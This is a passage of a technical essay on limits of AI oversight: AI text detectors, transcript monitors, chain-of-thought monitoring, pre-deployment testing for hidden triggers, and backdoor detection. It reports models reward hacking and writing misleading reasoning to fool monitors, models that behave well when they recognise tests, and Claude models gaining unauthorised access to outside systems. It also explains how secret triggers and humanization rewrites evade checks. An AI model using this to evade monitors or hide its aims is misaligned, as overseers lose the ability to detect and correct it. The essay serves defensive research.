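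The last column ignores sampling error. In the first row, a TV of 0.993 means the unavoidable average error is at most 0.35%, so the converse bound is practically vacuous for these texts. The other rows allow a substantial unavoidable error but do not prove that there is one. Part of the 36% comes from Pangram's cautious threshold. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also reports an AUROC of 0.98 for Pangram, which requires a TV of at least 0.8 by the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues. Some other threshold on the same score must therefore have error rates that add up to at most 20%.

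Flagging a lightly edited abstract could also count as either a success or a false accusation. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* counts it as a risk to honest authors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, but the paper's own benchmarks use a different definition. The total variation distance (TV) between "human" and "AI" text has no definite value until someone decides which group edited texts belong to.

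*Frontier models need only one text* found that the best closed general-purpose models match trained detectors when judging a single text, with false-alarm rates near zero. This accuracy is hard to reconcile with the view that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is already small for one text, at least when nobody is trying to hide the source. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's Sol, compared with $376 for Pangram.

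Deliberate evasion is still effective. In Epoch AI's test, detection rates dropped when the models imitated an author's style from writing samples. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites remained detectable after "humanization", a further rewrite meant to hide AI use. Sadasivan and colleagues had predicted that attackers would reduce TV by training models to mimic particular groups of people. The new figures are consistent with that prediction, but they could also mean that the detectors are using the wrong features, since a detection rate of 4% proves only that TV is at least about 0.04.

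The recent results on false accusations are more reassuring than Garland's example. His inequality also implies that if a detector catches a good share of AI text with few false alarms, few human writers are close to the AI. On the scientific abstracts, the 95% confidence interval for Pangram's false-alarm rate has an upper limit of 0.11%, and Pangram catches at least 54.8% of AI rewrites in every field. So at most about 0.2% of the human abstracts come from writers within a distance of 0.05 of the AI, compared with 10% in Garland's example. The share may be different for student essays.

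The probability that a flagged text is AI-generated also depends on how common AI text is. Schnell considers a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text. If 1% of essays are AI-generated, only about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-generated. At the same 1% share, with Pangram's false-alarm rate of 0.02% and a detection rate of 54.8%, about 96% of the flagged essays would be AI-generated, although the detector would miss almost half of the AI text.

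## Safety monitors that read a single transcript

Companies that run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as email and code) often have a second model monitor the agent. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor typically reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them. Larger systems add more layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of the model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigations. Because the monitor is a defender, a limit on its accuracy is bad for safety. A text detector can often become more accurate by reading more text from the same source, but for some violations a longer transcript does not improve the monitor's accuracy.

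### Violations that take two runs to show

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free, but must not let the reasons for busy slots affect what it offers. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In a second run, the only change is that the busy slot holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free, so each offer is acceptable by itself. But the offer changed with the reason the user was busy, which breaks the rule, and only a comparison of the two runs reveals this.

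Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a hyperproperty, because it constrains sets of runs instead of single runs. If two runs are enough to show a violation, it is a 2-safety hyperproperty. One example is a rule against leaking data between customers of a shared service, where a response to one customer leaks another's data if changing that data would have changed the response. Other examples are rules against a model underperforming on purpose when it believes it is being tested, or misbehaving when its input contains a hidden trigger.

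Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of such a rule. For any run, there could be a system that always produces that run. Its output depends on nothing, so it complies with the rule, and flagging the run would be a false alarm. The monitor therefore cannot flag any run.

The theorem is informative only for operators who require zero false alarms for every conceivable system. In the calendar example, a monitor could catch every leak by blocking all offers once the assistant has read the private entries, but it would also block many harmless ones.

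In their experiment, nine language models judged the steps of the scheduling violation one at a time, in ten scenarios with three repetitions each. Eight of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never blocked a step. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in 3 of 30 cases, but also in 1 of 30 cases without a leak. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time. When the same models saw both runs, eight flagged the pair in all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. An agent may still behave well when its monitor cannot detect a violation. In 80 scheduling episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pandey and colleagues found no leak, which puts the leak rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

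### The accuracy bound

A single transcript doesn't reveal a leak if the leaked record resembles the customer's own, but anyone can spot a phone number given in place of an address. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) therefore replaces the yes-or-no impossibility result with a bound that depends on how much the transcripts differ.

Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from runs with a leak. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of clean transcripts it approves and the share of leaks it blocks. Since this is one minus the average error, the two-point method gives

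balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV(P₀, P₁),

where TV is the total variation distance. A monitor that decides partly at random is a mixture of fixed rules, and its accuracy is an average of theirs, so it cannot exceed the bound either. The test from the Neyman–Pearson lemma reaches it exactly.

Xu calls the inequality classical and uses it as a benchmark for monitors. Xu calls the difference between the bound and a monitor's actual accuracy the oversight gap. It measures how much accuracy the monitor loses by not using evidence it received. Calculating the gap requires the exact value of TV, which nobody has for natural text.

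### A benchmark with a known distance

Xu built a benchmark in which TV follows from the design. Each transcript is a short exchange in which a user asks for a personal detail and an assistant states a value. Each of the 40 kinds of detail has a pool of four interchangeable values. The benchmark draws two different values from a pool, and a fair coin toss decides which belongs to the user and which to another customer. In a clean run the assistant states the user's value, and in a leak it states the other customer's. By symmetry, the stated value has the same distribution in both cases, so TV = 0.

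To make leaks more visible, the benchmark takes the leaked value from the pool of a different detail with probability λ, so the assistant might give a blood group as a delivery address. This mismatch never occurs in clean runs, and the remaining leaks look exactly like clean runs, so the total variation distance (TV) between leaking and clean runs equals λ. The cap on balanced accuracy is 50% at λ = 0, 75% at λ = 0.5 and 100% at λ = 1. A 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the right pool reaches the cap at every λ.

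Nine language models serving as monitors scored about 50% at TV = 0, as the theorem requires. At TV = 1 they averaged only 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the requested detail. Across the seven models tested both ways, the average at TV = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. At TV = 0 the instruction made no difference (50.3% before, 49.2% after).

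The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Much stronger models now exist, including several in Pandey and colleagues' experiment. Xu found no link between capability and the size of the gap, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link. The monitors also had at most 40 tokens for their verdict, too few to reason in writing first. The 60.9% figure is therefore weak evidence about current monitors, although the 50% at TV = 0 holds for any future model.

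The value of TV also has to be proved. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and two leading language models certified that no single transcript could reveal a leak. A statistical test then showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. The monitors had been using this pattern, and Xu withdrew three findings.

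### Three parts of a shortfall

A monitor can fall short of 100% because the transcript lacks the evidence, because the monitor lacks the background knowledge to recognise it, or because it fails to use what it knows. To separate these, Xu considers the class H of all monitors with a given stock of knowledge. Let TV_H be the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) that any monitor in this class can achieve, where A is the set of transcripts it approves. It is at most TV. Writing BA for balanced accuracy,

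1 − BA = (½ − ½TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½TV_H − BA).

The first bracket is the irreducible part, the second term is the knowledge part and the last bracket is the utilisation part. The three add up to the left-hand side because everything else cancels.

A control condition isolates the effect of knowledge. The leaked value is of the right kind, but the benchmark uses it only in leaks. TV is 1 because anyone who knew which value was reserved for leaks could identify every one. TV_H is 0, since general knowledge about addresses or blood groups doesn't help.

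| Leaked value | TV | Mean accuracy | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable with the user's own | 0 | 50.6% | 50 points | 0 | −0.6 |
| Right kind, reserved for leaks | 1 | 49.8% | 0 | 50 points | 0.2 |
| Wrong kind | 1 | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39.1 points |

The slightly negative entry is sampling noise. Only the irreducible part is a converse bound on all monitors. The other two parts depend on assumptions about what the monitor knows. Xu assigns the whole shortfall in the last row to utilisation, arguing that any language model can tell an address from a blood group. But under the original prompt, the monitor only had to judge whether the session was safe to release, and it could reasonably have taken a blood group in an address field for a harmless glitch. With the added instruction, it also knew that such a value comes from another customer's data.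 Some of the 39 points could therefore count as missing knowledge about what a mismatch means. Either way, a better prompt recovers most of them. Xu does not explain the 16 points that remain after the instruction.

### Running the request again

An operator can get the missing evidence by repeating the request with the other customer's data changed. If the answer changes too, it depended on that data. Monitors that Xu gave such a pair of runs averaged 65.8%. When they were also told to block if the stated values differed and approve if they matched, they averaged 90.0%, and individual models ranged from 70% to 100%. Six models given both this rule and the user's true stored value scored 100%.

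Asking the monitor to imagine the second run and apply the same rule gave 50.4%. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because the monitor computes the imagined run from the first transcript, so the imagined run adds no information about whether a leak occurred. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, whereas random guessing from a pool of four would match 25% of the time. The monitor usually repeated the value from the first transcript.

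Longer transcripts did not help either. Accuracy on single transcripts stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% for lengths from 2 to 64 turns. The monitors rarely recognised that the evidence was insufficient, and when they could answer that they were unable to verify the case, they did so 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean sessions. These are opposite faults for an operator, but they are equivalent under the bound because both leave balanced accuracy near 50%.

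Xu repeated the test on a real flaw in production server software that could give one customer's stored text to another. Accuracy was again about 50% on single transcripts and rose to more than 91% with two runs and the rule. The values still came from the symmetrical pools, so this confirms the mechanism but does not show how visible real leaks are. Xu also tested sycophancy, where a model's verdict follows the user's stated opinion, by reversing that opinion in the second run. Accuracy on single transcripts was again about 50%, but the remedy was less reliable than it was for the server flaw. Two runs and the rule gave 83.9% on average, but GPT-4o-mini stayed at 50%, and the rule lowered GPT-4o from 99% to 89%.

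### When outputs are random

If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, comparing two runs is enough to show whether there is a leak. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ without any leak. Detecting a leak then requires testing whether two distributions of answers differ. Xu proves that this takes Θ(1/ε²) runs under each condition, where ε is the total variation distance between the distributions. That is, the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/ε², up to constant factors.

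The lower bound comes from the two-point method. Suppose the answer is yes or no. In the compliant system, yes has probability ½ whatever the other customer's data is. In the leaking system, yes has probability ½ under one version of the data and ½ + ε under the other. The KL divergence between the two systems is about 2ε² for one pair of runs and 2kε² for k pairs. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance between the two sets of results to about ε√k. An average error below one third requires this distance to exceed one third, so k must be at least about 1/(9ε²).

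For ε = 0.05 that is about 45 runs under each condition, and for ε = 0.01 about 1,100. Comparing how often "yes" occurs under the two conditions has the same rate but a larger constant, so it takes roughly 150 runs at ε = 0.05. This is practical for a bank that reruns a few suspicious requests, but not for a service that wants to check every message for small effects.

The number is much smaller if the monitor ignores wording and compares only the requested detail. In the benchmark, such a monitor misses a leak only if all k runs produce the same one of the four values, which has probability 4^(1−k). The predicted balanced accuracy is 87.5% with two runs and 99.2% with four. Monitors scored 88.4% and 99.3%.

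Monitors that compare only part of a response miss leaks elsewhere in it. When the assistant mentioned a second, unrequested detail in passing, monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 1.4% of leaks in the unrequested one. Monitors told to block on any difference caught 90.4%, but also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions. Xu derives a limit for monitors that pick some parts of a response and block if any of them changes. If a response has 20 parts, each equally likely to carry the leak and each varying harmlessly 10% of the time, the best choice is to compare nine or ten parts, which gives a balanced accuracy of 59%. With 100 parts, the best choice gives 52%. This limit applies only to that blocking rule. A monitor with many runs could do better by learning how much each part normally varies.

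### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes that it will fake a test result, a monitor that reads the reasoning can intervene before the result appears. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) examines when reading the reasoning can help at all.

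They call the prompt X, the reasoning Z, the final output O and the property of interest Y, such as whether the code in the output cheats. Y must depend only on the output and the prompt. The monitor sees the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. Its uplift is the gain in accuracy over the best monitor that sees only the prompt, assuming that both are ideal. They prove that

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z|X)),

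where I(Y;Z|X) is the mutual information between the property and the reasoning once the prompt is known, in nats.

An ideal monitor's accuracy on a given prompt is the probability of the most likely value of Y. Reading the reasoning changes the distribution of Y, and the highest probability can rise by no more than the distance between the old and new distributions. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance in terms of the square root of the KL divergence between them. The average of that divergence over prompts and reasoning is the mutual information I(Y;Z|X). The proof uses the sum of all absolute differences as its distance, which is twice the total variation distance. This step needs only the total variation distance, so the stronger bound √(I(Y;Z|X)/2) also holds.

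The next step connects the property to the output. Since Y depends on the reasoning only through the output and the prompt,

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so if the reasoning shares no information with the output given the prompt, it shares none with Y, and the uplift is zero. Shared information is therefore necessary for uplift but not sufficient, because all of it can be in the last term. For example, the reasoning might determine a program's variable names but contain no clue about whether the program cheats.

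The condition that the mutual information must be above zero rules out uplift only when the reasoning is statistically independent of the output given the prompt. A justification invented after the model had settled on its answer would satisfy the condition, and so would a quotation from the answer. The condition is therefore vacuous for almost any current model.

Knowing how much information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy is more useful. If cheating and honest solutions are equally likely given the prompt, Fano's inequality implies that a monitor needs at least 0.119 bits about Y from the reasoning to be right 70% of the time, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. The square-root bound is looser and allows an accuracy of up to 91% at 0.119 bits. Its stronger version allows up to 70.3%, close to Fano's limit of 70%.

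Ruling out a good monitor with these numbers requires an upper bound on the information in the reasoning, but Anwar and colleagues' estimate of I(O;Z|X) is a lower bound. They compare how probable an output is given its own reasoning with how probable it is given the reasoning from other attempts at the same prompt, and divide the result by the length of the output. The estimate is sometimes negative, which true mutual information never is. In AI text detection, too, the available measurements bound the relevant quantity from the wrong side.

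### Training for informative reasoning

The estimate can also serve as a training reward. Anwar and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on three tasks where they could cheat. In the coding task, the model saw two of the three tests and could write code that passed only those. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and any translation that compiled earned the reward. A monitor of similar size read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating.

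In the first version, the model received a reward for passing the task's own check. The second version added a reward for convincing the monitor that the model was honest, and the third added one for informative reasoning. The last column below, calculated from the cheating rates, gives the accuracy of a monitor that ignores the reasoning and always returns the more common verdict.

| Task | Rewards | Cheating | Monitor accuracy | Constant verdict |
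|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Coding | Task, monitor | 72% | 28% | 72% |
| Coding | Task, monitor, information | 12% | 89% | 88% |
| Mathematics | Task | 99% | 32% | 99% |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor | 97% | 6% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor, information | 1% | 94% | 99% |
| Lean | Task | 85% | 16% | 85% |
| Lean | Task, monitor | 98% | 1% | 98% |
| Lean | Task, monitor, information | 26% | 51% | 74% |

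On mathematics and Lean tasks, the models' reasoning became misleading even when they were not rewarded for convincing the monitor. They wrote what looked like honest work and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. Rewarding them for convincing the monitor made this worse.

The monitor in the coding task was also more accurate when the information estimate was lower. It was right 92% of the time at 0.002 nats per output token and 28% of the time at 0.004. This does not contradict the theorem, which limits only the gain over a monitor that ignores the reasoning. When 96% of solutions cheat, a monitor that always reports cheating is right 96% of the time without using any information from the reasoning.

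For the same reason, the high accuracy after training with the information reward is weak evidence that the reasoning gave the monitor more information. On coding, this accuracy is barely higher than a monitor would get by always giving the same verdict, and on the other two tasks it is lower. The drop in cheating is much better evidence that the reward works. A separate model also rated how completely the reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. Compared with training on the task and monitor rewards alone, the information reward raised this score from 1.7 to 2.6 on coding and from 1.0 to 2.5 on Lean, but changed it little on mathematics.

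In another experiment, a smaller model had to solve equations while leading the monitor to predict a wrong answer. One run with the information reward produced reasoning that the monitor could not decipher. That run had by far the highest information estimate, and the monitor rejected almost all of its reasoning, though the model also failed at the equations. Anwar and colleagues use the term "information gap" for cases like this, where the monitor cannot predict from the reasoning what the model will do. They call the other source of error "elicitation error", which occurs when a monitor misjudges an output even if it can predict what the output will be.

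In the theory, Y depends only on the output and the prompt, so an ideal monitor that reads both gains nothing from also reading the reasoning. In practice, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors of reasoning detect misbehaviour better than monitors that see only actions. Real monitors have limited computing power, and a stated plan to cheat is easier to recognise than the same cheat in a long program. The theory also leaves out properties that are not visible in the output, such as whether the model knew it was being tested.

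The mutual-information condition could become informative if models do more of their reasoning internally. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers have observed OpenAI's Astra reasoning less in visible text. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) finds that models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more capable. Developers can influence this trend. In Anwar, Bakker and colleagues' *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), further training for mutual information restored most or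 all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded.

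## Testing a model's behaviour before deployment

Before a model is deployed, developers and outside evaluators run it on test inputs and estimate from its outputs how much harm it would do with real users. The testers are defenders, so a limit on what tests can reveal is bad for safety. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves several such limits for models that behave differently in use than under test. In a black-box evaluation, testers see only the model's inputs and outputs.

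### Random test inputs

Srivastava considers a model that behaves unsafely only on certain inputs, called triggers. A random test input is a trigger with probability ε, and a random user input is a trigger with probability δ. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1 for how harmful it is, and L is the average loss on triggers minus the average loss on other inputs. The testers want to know the deployment risk, the average loss in use. The deployment risk of a model with triggers is δL higher than that of a safe model that behaves identically on all other inputs.

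Triggers can exist without anyone having planted them. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose makers tested it almost entirely on roads without snow. δ is close to 1 for a customer in a snowy region, although ε was close to 0.

Suppose the testers try m random inputs. With probability (1 − ε)^m none of them is a trigger, and the results are then the same for both models. The total variation distance between the two sets of results is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m. By the two-point method, any rule for telling the models apart has an average error of at least (1 − ε)^m/2. An estimate of the risk provides such a rule: call the model unsafe if the estimate is above the midpoint between the two possible risks. Whenever this rule gives the wrong answer, the estimate is off by at least half the gap, or δL/2. Multiplying the two figures gives

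expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for at least one of the two models.

The table uses δ = 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵. The last column gives the smallest worst-case error any estimate can achieve for this pair of models, assuming testers recognise a trigger when they hit one. If they hit none, their best answer lies between the two risks, which makes the worst-case error δLq/(1 + q), where q = (1 − ε)^m.

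| Random tests | Chance of hitting no trigger | Srivastava's lower bound | Error of the best possible estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.046 | 0.13 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.000006 | 0.00002 |

Srivastava leaves open whether any method matches the bound. For this pair, the best estimate's error is two to four times the bound, so the bound gives the right order of magnitude. Without running any tests, an evaluator could report a risk halfway between the two possibilities and be off by 0.25. Ten thousand tests reduce that error only to 0.24, while a million make it nearly certain which possibility is true.

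This assumes that the test inputs contain some triggers. If they contain none, ε is zero and the bound stays at δL/4 however many tests the developer runs.

### How many tests it takes to hit a trigger

The chance of hitting no trigger in m random tests is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−mε). To keep it at or below η, it is enough to run

m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε

tests. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and a 95% chance of success, that is about 30,000 tests. Srivastava's theorem describes this number as a requirement, although the proof shows only that it is sufficient. The difference is negligible for rare triggers: the exact minimum here is 29,956 tests, and the rule gives 29,958.

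The rule also works in reverse. If 30,000 random tests turn up no unsafe output, the testers can be 95% confident that ε is below about 10⁻⁴. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, a service that handles ten million requests a day would produce 1,000 unsafe outputs daily, even if users' inputs followed the same distribution as the test inputs. The test result gives no limit on δ if the two distributions differ.

The number of tests rises further if a trigger doesn't always produce a recognisable failure. A model that misbehaves at random on one trigger in ten needs about 300,000 tests at the same ε.

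### Inputs that the testers choose

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Testers who think of snow as a possible trigger can drive the car in it, which raises the trigger rate in their tests from almost zero to almost one. Srivastava therefore also proves a bound for testers who choose each input based on all earlier outputs.

For this proof, the triggers themselves are random. Every possible input gets a random number between 0 and 1, and the input is a trigger if its number is below ε. The numbers for any m inputs are independent, so the outputs seen so far contain no clue about where the triggers are. Each new input has a probability ε of being one, however cleverly the testers choose it, and the chance of finding any trigger in m tests is at most mε. If they find none, they see exactly what a safe model would have produced. The resulting bound is

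expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound contains ε where the earlier one had δ. Because the triggers are scattered at random, users also hit them with probability ε on average, so the expected difference in risk is only εL. With ε = 10⁻⁵, L = 1 and 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.000002, compared with 0.11 for random inputs. It never exceeds εL/4, so it is tiny whenever ε is. Someone who skipped the tests and reported the safe model's risk would be off by only 10⁻⁵ on average, which makes the bound practically vacuous. The proof also assumes that users' inputs are spread over far more possibilities than the testers can try. If every user sent the same prompt, one test of that prompt would be enough.

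Srivastava remarks that random triggers cannot make δ much larger than ε, and that a large gap against testers who choose their inputs requires a computational assumption. The paper's construction for the second case uses a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret key. An input is a pair of n-bit strings, and it is a trigger if applying the function to the second string gives the first. Whoever supplies the inputs in deployment has the key and can make every input a trigger, so δ = 1. A random test input is a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Testers without the key cannot invert the function, and the construction also prevents them from computing it, since they could then produce triggers easily.

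The bound depends more on the secret than on the hard mathematical problem. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever an input contains a random 40-bit password, and half of all inputs in deployment contain it. Testers who try a million passwords have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The two-point argument gives an error of at least 0.125 for L = 1, however much computing power the testers have. Random triggers did not have this effect because the proof fixed the users' inputs before it drew the triggers. If testers can read the model's code, they might find a stored password there, so computational assumptions become necessary.

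The large gap therefore depends on somebody hiding a secret in the model and sending that secret in deployment. This is a realistic concern for a company that buys a model from an untrusted supplier, but it has little to do with a failure like the one in snow, which testers can find if they think to test for it. Srivastava also stresses that these are worst-case constructions and do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

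### Probing the model's internals

Testers who can read a model's internal activations have evidence that the black-box bounds don't account for. They can train a probe, a classifier that guesses from the activations whether a trigger is active. Its quality γ is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of ordinary inputs it clears, minus 1. γ is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

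The probe's mistakes are correctable on average. The share of deployment inputs it flags equals γδ plus its false-alarm rate, where δ here is the exact share of triggers. Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by γ recovers δ. Srivastava combines this with estimates of the loss on each kind of input, and concludes that the testers can estimate deployment risk to within t, with a failure probability of at most η, if they have

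m ≥ (18/(γ²t²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from deployment and as many from testing. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input has γ = 0.8. For t = 0.05 and η = 0.05, the formula gives about 62,000 inputs from each source. With γ = 0.2, it gives almost a million.

This is an achievability result, so it favours the defender, but it is of limited use before release because it requires a sample of what real users will send. Testers who have such a sample can also run the model on it and score the outputs. A standard inequality shows that 738 scored outputs are enough to estimate the average loss to the same accuracy without a probe. A probe is more useful when outputs are difficult to score.

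The proof has a gap too, because it treats all test inputs as informative about the loss on triggers, when only the triggers are. With ε = 10⁻⁵, 62,000 test inputs contain 0.6 triggers on average, too few to measure that loss. The estimate of how common triggers are in deployment does not have this problem.

### Backdoors from an unknown attacker

An attacker can plant a backdoor by replacing some of a model's training examples. In a 2017 case, a traffic-sign detector learned to read stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) asked whether one backdoor detector could catch every such attack without any information about the attacker.

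Clean training examples follow a distribution P₀ and poisoned ones a distribution P_b. A training set has N examples, either all clean or a mixture of clean and poisoned. In practice, the detector receives the trained model and some extra clean data. Pichler and colleagues prove their limit for a better-informed detector that has the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly. The limit also applies to a detector with less information, since it cannot do better. P₀ and P_b must be at a total variation distance of at least 1 − β, which makes them almost completely different when β is small.

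The proof resembles the birthday problem, which asks how many people must be in a room before two are likely to share a birthday. Let there be K possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly selects βK of them at random and draws every poisoned example from this selection. As long as no selected example is drawn twice, the poisoned training set looks like a random sample of clean data. The detector's average error on the worst attack is therefore at least about

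½ exp(−N²/(βK − N)).

With K = 10¹² and β = 0.001, the selection contains a billion examples. For a training set of 1,000 examples, the error is at least 49.95%, hardly better than a coin toss. For 10,000 it is at least 45%, and for 100,000 the bound falls to 0.002%. The bound drops sharply when N is around the square root of βK, here about 32,000, because repeats then become likely. If K is infinite, no training set is large enough to make repeats likely.

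Pichler and colleagues applied the bound to common datasets and calculated how many training examples a detector would need for an error of 10% with β = 0.001. Iris, a small table of flower measurements, would require about 60. The Adult census data would require at least 10⁹, and black-and-white images of handwritten digits would require at least 10¹¹⁶. They conclude that trying to design a universal detector is futile.

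The numbers for images are less informative than they look. K counts every possible arrangement of pixels, almost all of which are meaningless noise, and the proof assumes that all arrangements are equally likely in clean data, which is not true of real photographs. The attacker in the proof also draws the poisoned examples from the clean distribution, so each one is ordinary on its own. They would reduce the variety of the training data but would not necessarily create a harmful trigger. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that flags every large change in the training distribution, which is harder than flagging dangerous changes.

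A small example in the paper does involve a harmful change. Its data are points in a plane that belong to two classes, and the detector examines them along one fixed direction with a standard statistical test. An attacker who knows the direction poisons half of the 150 training points, reversing their labels and moving them so that the distribution along that direction stays the same. The classifier's decision boundary changes, but the test finds nothing unusual (p = 0.24). The example shows how an attacker can evade a particular detector whose method is public.

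Pichler and colleagues also prove a positive result, again for a detector that knows P₀. It counts how often each possible example occurs in the training set and raises the alarm if the frequencies are too far from P₀. If a fraction r of the data is poisoned, its error is at most α whenever

α > 2K exp(−2Nr²(1 − β)²/K²).

With ten possible examples, 10% poisoning and β = 0.001, about 30,000 training examples are enough for an error of 5%. With 1,000 possible examples, the formula gives about 530 million. The training-set size needed for this guarantee grows roughly with K², while the size below which the impossibility result applies grows with √K, so neither result covers the wide range of sizes in between.

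Restricting the possible attacks can make detection feasible for large K too. If a detector can learn from clean samples to recognise the kinds of unusual data that the attacker might use, with enough samples it does almost as well as one that knows both P₀ and P_b. Developers therefore need to specify which attacks their detectors cover. Pichler and colleagues also criticise almost all published defences for being tested only on backdoored models, where a detector that flags everything would score perfectly, and for lacking false-alarm rates on clean models.

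### Assurance in practice

Anthropic had to search for very rare events in 2026 after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a targeted scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, because the search for transcripts with possible internet access was incomplete. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

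If each incident counts as one transcript, a random sample would need about 250 million transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one incident. The targeted scan found three incidents in less than a thousandth of that number. It missed the fourth, which shows that targeting works only if the searchers know where to look. The four incidents cannot be used to estimate ε, because the transcripts were not a random sample and all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner.

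Developers also have to judge risks that have not yet appeared. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive "very unlikely", but for severe misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low. This difference fits the bounds above, because random tests quickly reveal behaviour that occurs everywhere but can miss behaviour confined to rare contexts. The report acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

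It also acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, may be more common than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, ε can be close to zero no matter how unsafe the model is in use, and more tests of the same kind do not help. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had raised this concern in March in its review of an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

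Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed this assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as a best guess, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions.

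Srivastava's model helps explain why limited capabilities can show that triggers add little risk when behavioural tests cannot. Triggers raise deployment risk by δL, which is at most L. If the most harm a model can cause is small, then L is small, and testers can bound the added risk without knowing ε or δ. With L = 0.01, triggers add at most 0.01 to the risk, even if every deployment input contains one.

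This argument requires a reliable measurement of what the model can do, and a model might deliberately underperform when tested. Anthropic's report therefore argues separately that strong covert capabilities are unlikely, and lists among its limitations the possibility that they are stronger than believed. The argument also weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4, a much weaker model. By October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it arose.

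## Accept-or-reject gates on a self-modifying system

An evaluation before release covers one version of a model, but some AI systems keep changing after release. Agents already revise their own prompts, code and tools, and a future system might rewrite its own parameters. Each change must be accepted or rejected. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether an automatic gate can keep accepting useful changes indefinitely while the total risk of accepting an unsafe one stays bounded. The gate is a defender, so a limit on it is bad for safety, because the operator then has to let some unsafe changes through or give up improvements.

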